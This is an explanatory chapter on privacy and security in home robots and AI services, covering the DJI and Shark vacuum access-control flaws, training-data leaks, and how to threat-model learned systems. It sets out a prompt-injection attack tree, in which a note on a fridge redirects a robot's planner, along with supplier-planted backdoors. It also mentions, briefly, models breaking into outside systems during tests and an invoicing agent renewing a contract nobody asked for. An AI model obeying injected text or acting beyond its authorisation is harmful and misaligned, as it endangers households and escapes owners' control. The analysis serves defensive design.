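Suppose the home robot photographs the table while laying it, and the picture includes a guest who has arrived early. The robot sends the image to the planner, and a copy goes into the manufacturer's log. If the robot then breaks a plate, an engineer may select the recording to study. A contractor may outline and label each plate and person, because many training methods need such labels. The labelled image then joins the training data for the robot's next model. A year later, the owner deletes the recording in the app.

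Deleting an image may remove only the copy in the owner's account. Backups, the contractor's computer and the training data may hold other copies, and the manufacturer has to know where they all are to delete them. Training on the image has also already changed the model's weights, so removing its influence may mean retraining. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Thales in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their sensitive data was. Thales sells data protection, so it has an interest in a low figure, but even if the true figure were much higher, many companies would be unable to promise complete deletion.

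Conversations with an AI service can leak in the same way. The service stores prompts in a chat history, may show some of them to reviewers who rate the answers, and may train later models on them. At each stage, more people and programs can access the data.

| Data | What it can reveal about the owner | What it can reveal about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Possessions, letters, medicines, computer screens | Visitors' faces, children, who was there together |
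| Sound | Conversations, arguments, phone calls | Guests' voices, the other side of a call |
| Maps | The size and layout of the home | Where a child or lodger sleeps |
| Movement logs | Daily routine, when the home is empty | When guests stay or a carer comes |
| Prompts | Health worries, legal trouble, plans at work | Friends, patients or colleagues whom the user describes |
| Uploaded files | Contracts, medical letters, unpublished work | Everyone the files name |
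| Stored memory | Habits and preferences gathered over months | Facts about relatives, kept after the conversation ends |

Unlike the owner, the early guest did not accept the manufacturer's terms and has no account for finding or deleting the picture. Someone whose email a friend pastes into a chatbot is in the same position and may never find out.

Even movement logs, which look like the most harmless entry in the table, can be sensitive, according to *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an analysis from CIIRC, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University. It argues that motor and position data collected over a long period show how people use a robot and, indirectly, how their rooms are arranged.

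### DJI: a genuine customer with too much access

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers and to build his own app. His app logged in with his vacuum's token, a secret string that showed he was a genuine customer. The servers gave him access to his own vacuum and thousands belonging to other people.

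The vacuums send their data through MQTT, a messaging system for connected devices. It uses topics, as ROS 2 does, but every message goes through a central server called a broker. The broker therefore has to keep one household's data apart from another's. Authentication checks who is connecting, and authorisation checks what they may do. If a client c asks to perform an action a on a device d, the broker should apply a rule such as

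allow(c, a, d) only if c is genuine, d belongs to c, and a is permitted for c

According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, DJI's message broker had no access controls for individual topics, so any authenticated client could subscribe to all of them. If 7,000 customers each own one vacuum, a rule that limits each customer to their own vacuum allows 7,000 pairings of customer and vacuum, compared with 49 million without the rule.

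The vacuums had always encrypted their connections with TLS, the standard protection for internet traffic, as DJI pointed out, but TLS did not address this flaw. It stops somebody on the network from reading a message on its way to the broker. Azdoufal received the messages from the broker over his own encrypted connection, so his app could read them.

The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes a live demonstration on 10 February. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's program listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. The vacuums sent their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning and the obstacles they met every three seconds. The reporter gave Azdoufal the serial number of a colleague's vacuum. Azdoufal saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, then obtained an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.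 DroneXL had reported at the product's European launch that the Romo stored its maps on the device, but the vacuum also transmitted the floor plan.

The evidence of camera access is weaker. Azdoufal said he had tested live video, sound and remote control with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked access to the colleague's camera and microphone, so Azdoufal showed only his own camera, which he opened without its PIN. DJI conceded a "theoretical potential" for strangers to watch live video. It attributed nearly all the activity it found to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI's later public account, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. The figure of about 7,000 is the number of vacuums whose data Azdoufal could reach, not the number of homes that somebody watched.

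DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January and released a first patch on 8 February that did not reach all its servers. On 10 February it told The Verge that it had resolved the problem, about half an hour before Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting. A second update that day completed the repair, and by the next morning his program no longer showed any. The PIN flaw took longer, but DroneXL reported in March that DJI had fixed it by late February. DroneXL also reported that DJI had promised a broader upgrade of the system and had paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery. DJI did not name the researcher, but Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email.

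DJI also noted that it keeps European customers' data on servers in the United States. Kevin Finisterre, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, replied that this does not stop DJI employees in China from reading it. A server's location may determine which country's courts can demand the data, but anyone with permission to open the data can do so from another country, as Azdoufal showed from Barcelona.

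### Shark: one certificate for a whole region

A flaw in Shark vacuums let an attacker run commands as root on other people's machines. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 extracted the digital certificate that identified his own vacuum to the manufacturer SharkNinja's service on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that SharkNinja's access policy did not restrict the certificate to that vacuum. Anyone who held it could send commands to other vacuums in the same AWS region, a geographical division of Amazon's cloud, and then reach live camera images, stored maps and the household's Wi-Fi password.

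Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester at the company Finite State, on how several weaknesses combined. Poor protection inside the vacuum let its owner extract the certificate, the cloud accepted that certificate for other people's devices, and those devices ran the commands the cloud delivered. An attacker could therefore get a working certificate by buying a vacuum. Someone who tested only the vacuum would have found that owners could break into their own machines, which would have seemed minor.

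In 24 hours, the researcher tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region. Of these devices, 673,816 (44%) answered a probe in a way that suggested they supported remote commands, but they were not compromised. He tested the takeover only on vacuums he had bought. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that attackers had used the flaw against customers.

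The count is also little help in estimating how many vacuums carried a certificate with excessive permissions. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* quotes tokay0 as saying that number was even harder to establish than the number of affected devices. An attacker needs only one such certificate, so the danger to households depends mainly on how many vacuums would have accepted commands sent with it.

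He reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and SharkNinja acknowledged the report on 12 March. In July the company promised to give a completion date by 10 July but did not. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the flaw was made public on 13 July. Articles from that week correctly described it as unpatched, but Rogerson dates the repair to 20 July, and SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware the next day that it had "completely addressed" the problem.

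Both companies could make the main fix on their own servers, as Unitree did when it added its missing ownership check. Owners didn't have to install anything, but until the company acted, they could do little except disconnect the vacuum.

Besides the DJI and Shark cases, The Verge cites 2025 tests in which South Korean government agencies found that hackers could watch live video from a Dreame vacuum and steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal model. Vacuums from Samsung and LG did well in the same tests, so it is possible to make secure products of this kind.

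### People who have permission to look

In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported the best-known leak of images from robot vacuums. Workers in Venezuela had posted pictures from Roombas in private groups on social media, including one of a woman on a toilet and another of a child's face. The workers were labelling images for Scale AI, a contractor of iRobot, which makes the Roomba. A correct permission check would not have prevented the leak, because the workers had legitimate access to the images in order to label them.

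According to iRobot, the pictures came from modified development robots that it never sold, used by employees or paid testers who had agreed to recording. The leak is therefore not evidence that ordinary Roombas sent such images. It shows how widely a picture can spread after someone agrees to its collection, and an adult tester's signature is weak consent for a child or visitor who walks past. Blurring people before the contractor saw the images would have helped, but robots have to recognise people to avoid them, and blurred figures are poor training examples.

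Australia's ABC reported in October 2024 that Ecovacs used photographs, video and voice recordings from customers' homes to train its AI models. The customers had joined a "product improvement" programme in the app, which did not tell them exactly what it would collect. The privacy policy allowed Ecovacs to keep using recordings that a customer had deleted. Ecovacs said it anonymised the data, but a picture of someone's living room may identify them even without a name.

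In the same year, according to The Verge, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums, chased pets with them and shouted racist insults through their speakers. Better security would have stopped the hackers, but it would not have helped customers in the training programme, who needed a clear explanation and a delete button that removed every copy of their data.

Humanoids for the home can also let an employee watch live. A 1X employee who steers NEO remotely has to see the room. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2025 that owners would be able to blur people in the operator's view and mark areas where the robot may not go. The owner's approval for each session is a stronger safeguard than anything the Roomba's testers had once their pictures reached a contractor. But a guest in the kitchen may not know that a person is looking through the robot's cameras. Blurring protects the guest better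 than the owner's approval does, though the operator would find it harder to hand somebody a hot drink safely. Recording the session is a separate issue, because 1X also wants data from customers' homes to improve the robot.

### What the Unitree G1 sent home

Telemetry is the status reports that a device sends to its manufacturer. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of it from a Unitree G1 robot on 9 September 2025, reading the messages before the robot encrypted them. Every five minutes, the robot sent about 4.5 kilobytes to servers that, according to the researchers, are in China, without notifying its operator. The reports covered the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the load on its computer, and a list of the services that were switched on.

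The reports the researchers describe contained no sound or video. They did find audio and video streams on the robot's internal network, along with software for sending video to the cloud, but wrote that their limited inspection could not confirm that any of this data left the robot. IEEE Spectrum kept this caveat, reporting that the telemetry "could potentially include" sound and images. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) omits it and summarises the research as an allegation that the G1 regularly transmitted both.

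The researchers report a data rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection during the recording. Over ten minutes, that would add up to about 77 megabytes, but two or three status reports come to less than 15 kilobytes. The researchers do not explain the difference. The rate may describe a short burst, or the connection may have carried much more data that they did not decode. Comparing longer recordings from a quiet, dark room and a busy one would help settle this, since sound and video normally take up more data when there is more to capture.

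The longer study by Mayoral-Vilches, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), calls such machines "mobile surveillance systems". That phrase claims more than the telemetry he captured can support, and his company sells robot security. The complaint about undisclosed reporting is still fair, because owners cannot object to a data transfer they haven't been told about.

Unitree responded in a statement of 29 September 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *Horrible news*: "Without user authorization, we do not collect any private or sensitive data." The statement and the recording may both be accurate, if Unitree does not count joint temperatures and battery readings as private. CIIRC would count at least some of the movement data as sensitive. It also cautions that nobody has repeated the measurements widely across firmware versions. According to Humanoid.guide, no independent audit had settled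 the dispute a year later.

### Conversations that outlast the chat

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that a DeepSeek database was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including readable chat messages and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz reported it, but it is unclear whether anyone else had found it first. Engineers keep logs like these to trace faults, often separately from the chat history that a user sees, so the text of a deleted conversation may remain in a log.

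A company may also be unable to keep a promise to delete users' data. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including logs of conversations that users had deleted and that OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. The publishers argued that the deleted conversations could contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and that people who used it to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its commitments to millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

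The publishers reasonably worried that OpenAI might erase evidence if it kept deleting its logs during the lawsuit. But the order to keep the logs covered far more conversations than could matter to the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The publishers then sought a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand it over. Removing names and email addresses lowers the risk, but someone who described a rare illness and a small employer might still be recognisable.

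The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

### What each protection costs

| Measure | Leak it prevents | Leak it leaves open | Function it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local processing | Exposure on the company's servers or to its contractors | An intruder on the robot itself | Larger cloud models, remote help |
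| Minimisation (collecting and sending only what the task needs) | Exposure of unnecessary details | Whatever the robot still sends | Details that turn out to matter later |
| Short retention | Exposure of old recordings | Live access, and copies somebody made earlier | History, and evidence about past attacks |
| Encryption in transit | Reading by someone on the network | Anyone the server lets in | Very little |
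| End-to-end encryption | Reading by the server and its other customers | A stolen phone or hacked robot | Cloud planning, labelling and search |

Local processing prevents the widest range of leaks, provided that the results also stay on the device. CIIRC compares three ways to approximate this with a G1. Keeping the robot permanently offline best prevents data from leaving it, but rules out updates and remote control. An isolated network with a local computer for the AI models keeps most functions, though someone has to buy and maintain the equipment. Rewriting the firmware may void the warranty, and the robot's software restarts telemetry programs that an owner tries to stop. CIIRC recommends the isolated network for most organisations, but few households could run one.

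Manufacturers can build data minimisation into the robot, so it doesn't require a network expert. The home robot could send its planner the text "three plates placed, one missing" instead of a picture with a guest in it. This protects the guest even if they know nothing about the robot's settings. But a description leaves things out, and a planner that receives only a count of plates will not detect broken glass on the floor.

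The effect of short retention is easy to calculate. If a device sends r messages a day and the company deletes each one after T days, a single breach exposes at most

N = r × T

stored messages from that device. A vacuum that reported every three seconds all day would send 28,800. With 30 days' retention a thief could take 864,000 of them, and with one day's retention 28,800. Actual retention periods can be much longer. SharkNinja's *Connected Devices Privacy Notice* allows the company to keep personal information for as long as a customer has an active account, and possibly for six years after a purchase so that it can honour its guarantee. A shorter period would not have stopped Azdoufal from reading messages as they arrived. It also makes attacks harder to investigate, since DJI could not have looked for signs of misuse in logs it had already erased.

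With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end hold the keys, such as the vacuum and its owner's phone. The broker would pass on video it could not read, so a customer it wrongly let in could not watch the video either. This works well for a live camera feed but not for a cloud planner or a chatbot, because the model at the other end has to read the prompt. A provider can limit the exposure of prompts with processors that decrypt them only in a sealed area closed to its own staff, but it then loses some of its ability to investigate abuse.

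## How is a threat model drawn for a learned system?

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, who might attack it, and by what routes. It helps a manufacturer decide which attacks on its own product justify defenses such as local processing, short retention and encryption, each of which limits what a robot can do. The best time to write one is during design, when it is still easy to move a component or remove a permission.

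*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) describes five steps for drawing a threat model. A team states which security properties the system should have, surveys its parts and connections, selects the parts that matter for security, lists the threats to them, and checks whether known attacks show that the system is vulnerable.

### Mapping the home robot

The survey usually produces a data-flow diagram with four kinds of elements. External entities are people or systems outside the designer's control, processes are programs that work on data, data stores hold data, and data flows move it between elements. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries that the flows cross.

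For the home robot, the assets include the people and objects in the house, the camera images and sound, the calendar, the weights of the VLA, and the ability to stop the arm. Possible attackers include a guest who can leave a note in view, a stranger who can send calendar invitations, someone on the home network, another customer with a genuine account, and a supplier of training recordings. The threat model excludes anyone who already has root on the robot. This exclusion should be written down, because readers may otherwise assume that the threat model covers such attackers.

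| Data flow | What it carries | Trust boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Room to robot | Speech and camera images | Between anyone in the house and the robot |
| Robot to planner | Requests, images, progress reports | Between the home and the manufacturer's cloud |
| Calendar to planner | Entries, including other people's invitations | Between outsiders and the owner's assistant |
| Planner to VLA | Short instructions | Between the cloud and the robot |
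| VLA to motor controller | Chunks of arm movements | Between a learned component and the arm |
| Planner to log | Images and reports | Between the owner and the manufacturer's staff |
| Supplier to VLA | Training recordings | Between outside firms and the manufacturer |

Placing the boundaries takes judgement. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare system, used eight and assumed that flows inside each one were secure. If the home robot's designer drew a single boundary around everything on board and made the same assumption, the analysis would miss the flow from the VLA to the motor controller, where an attacker on the robot's internal network could forge messages.

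### STRIDE's six classes

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft, lists six kinds of threat to look for. Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else, tampering is changing data, and repudiation is denying an action when no record can prove it happened. Information disclosure exposes data to the wrong people, denial of service makes a system unavailable, and elevation of privilege gives someone more permissions than they should have.

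Which classes apply depends on the type of element. In the standard scheme, an analyst checks a process for all six, a data flow for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and a data store for those three plus repudiation. The analyst checks external entities only for spoofing and repudiation. The home robot's seven flows and three main processes (the planner, the VLA and the motor controller) already produce 39 questions.

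Mauri and Damiani adapt STRIDE to learned systems by first listing the assets that each stage of a model's life produces, from raw data to the deployed model. For each asset, they ask how it could fail and which security property the failure would violate. Each property corresponds to one class of threat in STRIDE. Labelled training data, for example, fails if someone adds false items or changes the labels, which violates authenticity and integrity, so the analyst looks for spoofing and tampering.

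One example is a threat model for a solar energy company's system that predicts equipment failures. The company's measuring devices signed their readings, so an attacker could not insert false ones. But the company added the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures did not protect the labels from tampering.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, use a name that Mauri and Damiani had already given their own method, but they start from the threat classes and give each one a new meaning:

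| STRIDE class | The property it violates, as Mauri and Damiani define it for a model | The threat, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz adapt it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity: the output verifiably came from this model | Imitating a trusted model to collect people's prompts |
| Tampering | Integrity: outsiders cannot change or add to the information the model uses or produces | Poisoning the training data or the model |
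| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Losing the records that link an output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: using the model reveals only its input and output | Recovering training data through queries |
| Denial of service | Availability: the model's outputs are useful and clearly differ from noise | Exhausting computing power with costly inputs |
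| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: only authorised parties can supply inputs and receive outputs | Getting past the model's safety training |

The second column is broader, which helps with robots. FreezeVLA stops a robot arm without using up any computing power, so it violates Mauri and Damiani's version of availability but does not fit the newer description of denial of service. A printed patch changes the model's visual input while the model is running, and none of the six adapted threats clearly describes that. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their framework does not yet cover attacks on models that take several kinds of input. Mauri and Damiani's authorisation property suits a service with a login, but it suits a robot less well because anyone who walks past the camera supplies an input.

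Methods also differ in how they classify prompt injection. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, classify it as tampering, while Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify it as elevation of privilege because it bypasses safety training. Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, add a seventh class for attacks specific to AI agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) splits tampering in two, because text that enters a prompt and data that enters a tool pass through different software. That split is useful, since each kind needs its own fix. Otherwise, the label matters less than whether the method leads the analyst to look for prompt injection at all.

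### Eight threats to the home robot

The table below assumes an analyst who knows ordinary software well but has never worked with learned models.

| Threat | STRIDE class | Does STRIDE find it unaided? | What the analyst has to know about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the home network sends forged movements to the motor controller | Spoofing | Yes | Nothing |
| Another customer reads this household's log | Information disclosure | Yes | Nothing |
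| Someone cuts the link to the planner in the middle of a task | Denial of service | Yes | Nothing |
| After an accident, nobody can tell what caused the movement | Repudiation | Partly | Records must include the images, retrieved text and model version, as well as the command |
| A supplier's recordings plant a backdoor in the VLA | Tampering | Partly | A file can contain a backdoor even if nobody altered it on the way |
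| A note in the kitchen changes the plan | Tampering or elevation of privilege | No | The planner may treat writing in an image as an instruction |
| The VLA's movements reveal whose recordings trained it | Information disclosure | No | Normal outputs can leak training data |
| The planner takes an action the owner never authorised, without an attacker | Elevation of privilege | No | The model chooses its own actions |

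The note would get through even though the connection is secure, because it is part of a genuine image. An analyst who asks only whether anyone can tamper with the camera images could therefore miss it.

Nagaraja and colleagues found that repudiation was possible at every trust boundary in their model of a ground robot because no component kept a log that would show whether it had been altered. After an accident, investigators could not tell whether the robot had moved because of an operator's instruction, the model's plan, a sensor reading or network interference.

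### An attack tree for the note on the fridge

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and divides it into the conditions that would achieve it. Here the goal is for the arm to follow a note on the fridge and put the plates on the floor. All four numbered conditions must hold for the attack to succeed.

1. The note reaches the planner. This requires both:
   - Somebody leaves it where the camera will see it.
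   - The robot sends the planner the image, or a description that repeats the words.
2. The planner changes its plan. This requires either:
   - It treats the note as an order to move the plates.
   - It treats the note as a fact, for example that the table has wet paint on it.
3. No check stops the new plan. This requires both:
   - Nothing compares the plan with the owner's request, or the comparison misses the change.
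   - No fixed rule keeps the arm from putting plates on the floor.
4. The robot can carry out the plan. This requires both:
   - The VLA has learned the necessary movements.
   - The arm can reach the floor.

A defender can stop the attack by making any one of the four numbered conditions false. Where a condition has alternative branches, the defender has to close all of them, because the attacker needs only one. A rule against obeying written orders closes the first branch of condition 2 but leaves the wet paint branch open. Sending the planner a text description instead of an image would make condition 1 false only if the description left out the writing. In one attack that Nagaraja and colleagues trace, the software that describes the camera image passes the attacker's words on to the language model.

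The tree for a malicious calendar invitation would differ mainly in condition 1, so a good check at condition 3 could stop both attacks. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, looked for such shared points by mapping the steps of attacks on OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised version of Cline installed. It identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

Nagaraja and colleagues found that nothing in their own model met condition 3, because no component between the user and the robot independently checked whether a plan was safe. They worked from a diagram and published attacks, and have not yet tested the analysis on a physical robot. They also excluded poisoned models, so their method would have to be extended to cover a backdoor planted by a supplier.

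### Threats without an attacker

The plates could end up on the floor even without a note, if the planner classified the table as too crowded. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed several incidents in which their models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. A threat model that lists only human attackers would miss such events.

One remedy is to draw the model outside the trust boundary. Nagaraja and colleagues treat their cloud language model this way, as an untrusted adviser, so every plan it returns has to cross a boundary. But STRIDE's standard scheme checks an external entity only for spoofing and repudiation, so an analyst who followed it would check whether someone could impersonate the model but not whether the real model might be wrong. Nagaraja and colleagues avoid this gap by also examining the returning data flow, where they classify an unsafe plan as tampering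 even when no attacker has altered it. It would be clearer to add a seventh question to STRIDE's six, asking of every flow that leaves a model what the worst outcome would be if the model sent any command the flow allows.

### Privacy needs its own questions

A robot can withstand every attacker in the table and still mishandle a guest's data. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed LINDDUN to find such problems. Analysts apply it to a data-flow diagram, as they do with STRIDE, but it has seven classes: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness (which includes being unable to intervene) and non-compliance.

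Linking could mean combining the home robot's movement logs with the calendar to work out when a particular guest usually stays. Detecting could mean inferring from a burst of encrypted traffic that somebody is at home. Unawareness applies to the guest who arrived early and never learned that the robot had kept a picture.

STRIDE and LINDDUN conflict over non-repudiation. It is a goal in STRIDE because a reliable record shows who did what, but a threat in LINDDUN because the same record can prove something a person had a right to keep private. A log that links an image to an arm movement would help investigators after an accident, but it would also prove that a particular guest was in the kitchen that night. The manufacturer could delete images sooner than commands, but it might then be unable to show that a note had caused the accident.

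### Catalogues of known attacks

STRIDE lists the kinds of threats to look for but doesn't describe how attackers carry them out. Public catalogues describe these methods, but they change quickly, so a threat model should include the catalogue version used.

MITRE's ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional computers and networks, and its ATLAS covers attacks on systems that use AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques for company systems in the October version of ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques in ATLAS version 5.0.0, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 by November 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and expanded its coverage of AI agents.

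The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from a community of software security specialists, ranks broad types of risk. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. SC Media reports that prompt injection still ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than its task needs.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, revised in March 2025, classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can do. For a printed patch, the analyst would have to state whether the attacker has the VLA's weights, because that greatly affects how plausible the attack is.

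No single threat catalogue fully covers a home robot. Nagaraja and colleagues found that ATT&CK, ATLAS and the OWASP list each address one layer of a robot, although a single attack can pass through all of those layers.

### Three methods on one company's system

Few studies have tested these methods on a real product. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three of the methods to a smaller company's software, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The software's diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

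The researchers chose the methods from eight they found in a literature search. AIaaS applies STRIDE to groups of assets, such as data and models. ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or its inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds AI assets such as prompts to the diagram and uses software to look up threats in public catalogues. The researchers applied each method to the four processes involving AI and to the data flowing in and out of them, then compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list.

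| Category in the 2025 list | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | Rank in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found | 2 |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found | 5 |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed | 10 |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed | 3 |
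| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed | 8 (as the similar "hidden context exposure") |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 9 |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found | 6 |

All three methods missed five of the nine applicable categories. They found no supply-chain threats, even though the company rents its language model from an outside provider. They also missed improper output handling, in which other software uses a model's output without checking it, a weakness EchoLeak depended on. Another category they missed, excessive agency, has since risen from sixth to third in OWASP's ranking, so that omission now looks more serious.

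The comparison measures coverage quite crudely, because a method gets credit for naming a category whether or not an attacker could exploit that threat in this system. The researchers also had to decide which OWASP category each threat belonged to and left out doubtful matches, which may have lowered the scores. One system is too few to rank the methods for general use, but all three had the same gaps, which probably matter in other systems too.

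Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on all seven measures, including the effort of regular use, and gave every method its lowest marks for finding threats that involve people's behaviour. One wrote of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". They also asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to their work-tracking system. But they had only read a report on the results and had not applied the methods themselves, so their views on effort are guesses.

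Automation could reduce the effort, though there is still little evidence that it does. Bandara and colleagues trained models to find threats in pictures of diagrams, using about 1,200 computer-generated examples. Success on these examples is weak evidence that the models would work on the untidy diagrams engineers draw. Grofsky (2025) compared more than 8,000 threats generated by a tool called AegisShield with 243 written by experts, and found them similar in meaning. That is encouraging for routine threats, but the comparison cannot show whether the tool would find threats the experts had missed.

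### What a risk score assumes

A long list of threats needs an order of priority. A common method gives each threat a likelihood L and an impact I, both from 1 to 5, and multiplies them:

R = L × I

In STRIDE-AI, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz call a score of 20 or more critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

Multiplying likelihood by impact treats the levels as quantities, so that a likelihood of 4 is twice a likelihood of 2. Usually the levels only show rank. Suppose that likelihood 5 means once a week and 2 means once a century, while impact 2 is the loss of a €20 plate and 5 is an injury costing €1 million. Losing a plate every week costs about €1,040 a year, and the injury costs an average of €10,000 a year, yet both threats score 10.

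The bands can also give rare disasters a low priority. STRIDE-AI gives poisoned weights as an example of likelihood 1, because the attack takes significant resources. Even with the highest possible impact, the score is 5, which counts as low. A VLA with a backdoor that makes it injure someone would therefore go to the bottom of the list.

DREAD, an older method, averages a threat's scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a solar example, Mauri and Damiani scored spoofing of the training data at 4.0 and tampering at 4.4. Raising one of the five spoofing scores by two points would make the two averages equal. Mauri and Damiani note that DREAD's ratings are subjective, and they used it only for a quick first assessment.

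### Why a laboratory success rate is not a likelihood

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their framework on a chatbot that read customers' emails. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. They then removed markup from retrieved documents and placed each email between labels marking it as untrusted. The success rate fell to about 15%. They lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2, which reduced the risk score from 20 to 10.

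However, their likelihood scale measures the skill and tools an attacker needs, and neither had changed. The lower success rate also may not last, because adaptive attackers in tests by Nasr and colleagues defeated Spotlighting, which marks text in a similar way.

Even an accurate success rate supplies only one part of the risk. For a fleet of robots, the expected number of harmful incidents in a year is

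N × a × s × h

where N is the number of robots, a the average number of attempts on each one per year, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the chance that a success causes harm. A laboratory measures s, because the researchers make every attempt themselves. If s is 80%, h is 10% and there are a million robots, one attempt per 10,000 robots a year leads to about 8 harmful incidents. One attempt per 100 robots leads to 800, with exactly the same laboratory result.

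How often attackers try a method also depends on how well it works, since they tend to drop methods that fail and share those that succeed. Past incidents are therefore an uncertain guide to future attacks. Invicti, a security company, reports that OWASP kept prompt injection first in its ranking despite low incident counts, citing a "defense effect", which apparently means that existing defences keep the counts down.

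ATLAS deals with part of this problem by labelling each technique with the strength of the evidence for its use. The label "feasible" means only that researchers have shown the technique works. A threat model can likewise record separately who could attempt an attack, how often it succeeded and against which defences, how bad the result could be, and whether anyone has used it outside a laboratory. If the manufacturer replaces the home robot's planner, its engineers then know that they have to measure again how often the note on the fridge works, and that any guest can still put one there.

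## How is access controlled when a model chooses the actions?

A guest can always leave a note where the home robot will read it, and nobody can guarantee that the planner will ignore it. The manufacturer can still limit what the planner can do afterwards, but requiring a login is not enough. The DJI and Shark vacuums leaked because the companies authenticated each connection without properly limiting what it was authorised to do.

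Authorisation is harder when a model chooses the actions, because nobody has listed them beforehand. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices. The agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The login is genuine, and the vendor and amount may be within the rules. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably have asked a manager, and conventional software would have stopped because its rules didn't cover renewals.

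### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a fault in a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it stored usage statistics. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records, which the user had no permission to change.

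Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The program has legitimate permissions, and someone who lacks those permissions gets it to use them on their behalf. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but not whose request the compiler was carrying out.

A model that holds its user's full credentials is a confused deputy that attackers can misuse in far more ways than the compiler in the original example, whose user could influence only a file name. Text in a model's context can influence which tool it calls, what it sends and to whom. If the home robot's planner logs in to the owner's calendar and email as the owner, it can do anything there that the owner can. A stranger's note enters the same context as the owner's request, and the mail server receives the same valid login whichever of them prompted the email. EchoLeak exploited the same weakness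 in Copilot.

### Permission by user, task and source

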